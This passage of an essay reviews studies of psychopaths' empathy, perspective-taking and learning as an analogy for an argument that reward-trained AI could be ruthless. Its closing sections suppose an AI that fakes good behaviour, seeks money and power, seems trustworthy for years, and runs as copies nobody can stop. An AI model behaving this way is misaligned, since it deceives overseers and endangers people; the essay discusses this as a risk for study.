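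When the psychopathic offenders simply watched, brain regions involved in movement, emotion and touch responded less than in the control group. When they were asked to empathize, most of the difference disappeared. These men therefore seem able to respond to other people's feelings but do so less automatically.

A larger study by Jean Decety and colleagues points the other way. In that study, 121 imprisoned men looked at pictures of people in pain and imagined the pain happening to themselves or to somebody else, according to Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025). *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that regions linked to empathy became active when psychopathic men imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined another person's. Imagining another person's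 pain instead increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region that often responds to reward. Some of the men may have enjoyed the thought, but the ventral striatum responds to many things, so its activity is weak evidence of pleasure.

Watching hands touch is different from watching bodily injuries, and the studies used different comparison groups, so neither result refutes the other. Results from other scans are also mixed. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021) reports that the reduction was specific to fear in a study of 94 offenders. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, violent scenes produced stronger responses in psychopathic offenders than in controls, including in regions where other researchers had found weaker ones.

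Even if Meffert's result is right, a gap between automatic and deliberate empathy can't fully explain callousness. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting that autistic people may show the same gap, and autistic people are not generally callous. In the circuit that Byrnes proposes for human sympathy, people have to think of someone as a person before that person's pain becomes unpleasant to them. If psychopaths seldom do this unprompted, the problem may be in what triggers the reward rather than in the reward itself.

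### Taking another person's view unprompted

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested 106 male prisoners for a similar gap in tracking what someone else could see. The men looked at a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure facing one of them. If one dot is in front of the figure and one is behind it, the participant sees two dots while the figure sees one. Most people are slower to report their own count when the figure's count differs, which suggests that they work out what the figure sees even though they don't need to.

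The more psychopathic prisoners showed less of this interference, and prisoners who showed less of it had more assault charges. The more psychopathic prisoners still took the figure's perspective accurately when the task required it. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Arielle Baskin-Sommers, who led the work at Yale, thinks psychopaths consider other people's thoughts only when it serves a goal.

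This is close to what Byrnes expects of a callous agent, but psychologists disagree about what the dot task measures. A figure facing a wall may simply draw attention to that wall, as an arrow would. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* reports that arrows and even two-colored blocks caused some interference, although a person caused the most. According to *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project, Drayton's had been the only study to use the task to investigate psychopathy, so the finding depends on one sample.

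Psychopaths' deliberate understanding of other people also has limits. Chang and colleagues conclude that psychopaths are generally good at inferring what someone believes, but that the results for emotions are mixed. In one study, adult psychopaths could tell that a cartoon character loved an object, but they had trouble with questions about one character's feelings in relation to another's. In another, callous adolescents were worse than their peers at judging what the people in a 15-minute film of a dinner party were feeling.

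A missing social reward could itself cause such gaps. Someone who doesn't find other people's happiness rewarding has less reason to pay attention to it and so gets less practice recognizing it, just as the simulated cheetah got too little practice running backward. If this explanation is right, an agent with no concern for people might understand them a little worse, but it would still learn whatever it needed in order to use them.

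### Intelligence and learning

Psychopathy scores barely predict intelligence, though films often portray psychopaths as geniuses. In 2019, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined 143 studies of intelligence and antisocial traits and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores, which accounts for about half of 1% of the variation. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only 20 of their offenders. The psychopaths averaged 82 and the others 93, but with just seven psychopaths the difference was not statistically significant.

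This is good evidence that callousness and intelligence can vary separately within the human range. But psychopaths have particular trouble learning from the consequences of their actions, which IQ tests don't measure.

Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) tested passive avoidance, or learning to hold back from an action that brings punishment. Prisoners saw a series of numbers and had to learn by trial and error which ones to respond to. Psychopaths responded to the wrong numbers more often than other prisoners when right responses earned money and wrong ones lost it, but they did just as well when the task involved only punishment. They could evidently learn from punishment, but the prospect of a reward seemed to distract them from it.

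In a later experiment, Newman and colleagues gave prisoners a card game that they could quit at any time. The chance of winning began at 90% and dropped by ten percentage points after every ten cards, until it reached zero. A player who quits after 50 cards can expect 35 wins and 15 losses, while one who plays all 100 can expect 45 wins and 55 losses. Psychopaths tended to play too long. When the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card, the difference between psychopaths and other prisoners disappeared.

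Reversal learning is the ability to change a choice that is no longer rewarded. Salima Budhani and colleagues found in 2006 that psychopathic offenders were about as good as others at learning which of two options was usually rewarded, but had trouble switching when the better option changed. The equivalent in the parcel robot would be a critic that learned well at first but updated poorly when the rewards changed.

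Some psychopaths seem less afraid even of their own pain. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* lists an experiment by Niels Birbaumer and colleagues (2005) with ten psychopathic offenders and ten controls. Participants learned that a certain face came before a painful squeeze. The psychopaths could tell which face predicted pain, but they showed no physical sign of anticipating it, and a frontal brain region that was active in the controls stayed inactive. They had knowledge without motivation, as the analogy requires, but the motivation they lacked was fear of their own pain rather than concern for other people.

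*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* found something similar in about 40 dementia patients. Those with more psychopathic traits overall were less reluctant to harm others and showed no clear difference in how much they minded harm to themselves. But patients who scored high on callous traits in particular minded both kinds of harm less.

Psychopathy therefore involves more than one missing reward in an otherwise normal mind. In *It is almost like every situation a psychopath encounters is brand-new*, Dolan (2017) reports that Baskin-Sommers blames psychopaths' behavior more on poor decisions than on a general lack of emotion. However, some of these poor decisions may come from antisocial behavior in general. Stéphane De Brito and colleagues (2013) compared violent offenders with and without psychopathy, all of whom had antisocial personality disorder.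 Both groups did worse than non-offenders, to a similar degree, at reversal learning and learning from punishment. If that holds generally, callousness may not require poor learning, and the two may often appear together because researchers recruit so many psychopaths from prisons.

### Whether psychopaths refute moral rationalism

In 2002, the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths pose a problem for the stronger form of moral rationalism, which says that any rational person who recognizes a wrong has some motivation to avoid it. Most of the students he asked about a psychopath who didn't care at all about hurting people thought that the psychopath still understood it was wrong. Nichols also argued that psychopaths' unusual moral judgments come from an emotional defect, because he saw no failure of reasoning that could explain them.

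Jeanette Kennett replied that psychopaths do reason badly about what to do. They abandon their own plans and neglect their future interests, as though only their present wants gave them a reason to act. She contrasted them with autistic people, many of whom find it hard to read others' feelings but take morality very seriously. She concluded that moral concern depends more on caring about reasons than on empathy. Heidi Maibom similarly argued in 2005 that psychopaths' poor attention and disregard for consequences are failures of practical reason, which a rationalist would expect of people who behave so badly.

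The card game supports Kennett and Maibom, since anyone who keeps playing a losing game is failing by his own standards. If they are right, psychopaths are not clear examples of people who reason well but don't care. But a rationalist also has to show that the poor reasoning causes the callousness. Many people are impulsive and bad at planning but still kind, and the offenders without psychopathy in De Brito's study had similar learning problems.

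The dispute has limited bearing on AI. If a developer fixed every failure that Kennett and Maibom describe, the parcel robot would plan better, but its reward would still contain no penalty for a pedestrian's fall. A rationalist could reply that a truly rational agent would see a reason to add that penalty. Evidence from psychopaths can't settle whether this is true, because on the rationalist's account they aren't fully rational.

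### Whether therapy teaches psychopaths to fake empathy

Byrnes claims that psychologists who try to teach sociopaths to care about others accidentally teach them to fake empathy better. He cites Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, which calls one man's conversations about empathy an "empathy-faking finishing school". Ronson was writing about Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario that ran an unusual program in the 1960s and 1970s.

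The original study, by Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992), followed former patients for about ten years on average and compared them with similar offenders who had not gone through the program. These are the approximate percentages who committed another violent offense:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 77 | 55 |
| Other offenders | 22 | 39 |

Rice and colleagues suggested that the program had taught everyone social skills, which psychopaths then used to exploit people. But they measured violent offenses and did not test whether patients had gained empathy or learned to fake it. The program was also very different from ordinary therapy. Patients ran much of it themselves and had to take part, sometimes on LSD and sometimes naked in a locked room for days. The men were not randomly assigned to the program, so other differences between the groups may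 explain part of the result.

Later work weakened the claim that treatment makes psychopaths worse. In 1999, Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree reported that among sex offenders with high psychopathy scores, those who had behaved best in treatment were the most likely to commit serious new offenses. When Barbaree repeated the analysis in 2005 with a longer follow-up and better records, he no longer found this pattern. Karen D'Silva and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in 2004 and concluded that most had designs too weak to show whether treatment helped or harmed psychopaths.

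Some programs appear to help. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied young offenders with many psychopathic traits at the Mendota center in Wisconsin, which rewards good behavior every day. Similar offenders who received conventional treatment elsewhere were more than twice as likely as those treated at Mendota to commit a violent offense within two years. This study was not randomized either. Its result fits Byrnes's concession that destructive sociopaths may improve when good behavior is in their own interest, particularly if it keeps them out of prison.

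We can't tell from these studies whether anyone came to care about other people. A young man who stops attacking people because he minds hurting them has the same record as one who stops because he wants to stay free. Byrnes may be right that some psychopaths learned only to fake empathy, but the evidence is anecdotal. Developers who train an AI with rewards for good behavior and then check only its behavior will face the same uncertainty.

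### Where the comparison misleads

Psychopaths still have most human drives, and Chang and colleagues list money, power and thrills among their goals. An AI need not enjoy danger or dominating people. It might seek money and power because they help with almost any goal, but it would not start a fight out of boredom. A psychopath also wants comfort and dislikes prison, which gives other people some influence over him that they might not have over an AI. Byrnes expects an AI's motives to seem stranger than any human's, because the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest are unlike those of any living thing.

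Impulsiveness makes many psychopaths less dangerous than a careful planner would be. In the earlier example of a theft worth 10 with a fine of 100, a callous but patient agent leaves the money alone when the chance of getting caught is 20%. An impulsive thief who gives the fine only 30% of its proper weight values the theft at 8 − 6 = 2 and takes the money despite the risk. The patient agent waits for a safer opportunity, so it would commit fewer crimes, get caught less often and might seem trustworthy for years. The people in these studies were mostly in prisons or secure hospitals, so we know much less about callous people who plan well.

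Psychopaths also live among people who can stop them. If 1% of people are psychopaths, the other 99% can warn each other, call the police and refuse to deal with them. A company might run thousands of copies of the same callous agent, and the copies might be able to do things that nobody could prevent. So we can't infer much about how that would turn out from the fact that human societies survive their psychopaths.

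Comparing an AI to a psychopath can also make the AI seem kinder than it would be. If Meffert is right, psychopaths can empathize when instructed to, and therapists can try to build on that capacity. An agent rewarded only for profit might have no such capacity. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, and a man with a very high score may still be fond of his dog, while an AI's concern for people could be exactly zero.

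Byrnes's argument requires only that an AI be indifferent to people, not malicious. The word "psychopath" suggests malice because people think of killers who enjoy their victims' fear, and Decety's scans are weak evidence that a few psychopaths may take some pleasure in others' pain. The parcel robot, by contrast, gains nothing from knocking someone over and would take the same route if the street were empty. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says he is happy to have ruthless AIs play chess and design chips, where ruthlessness hurts nobody.
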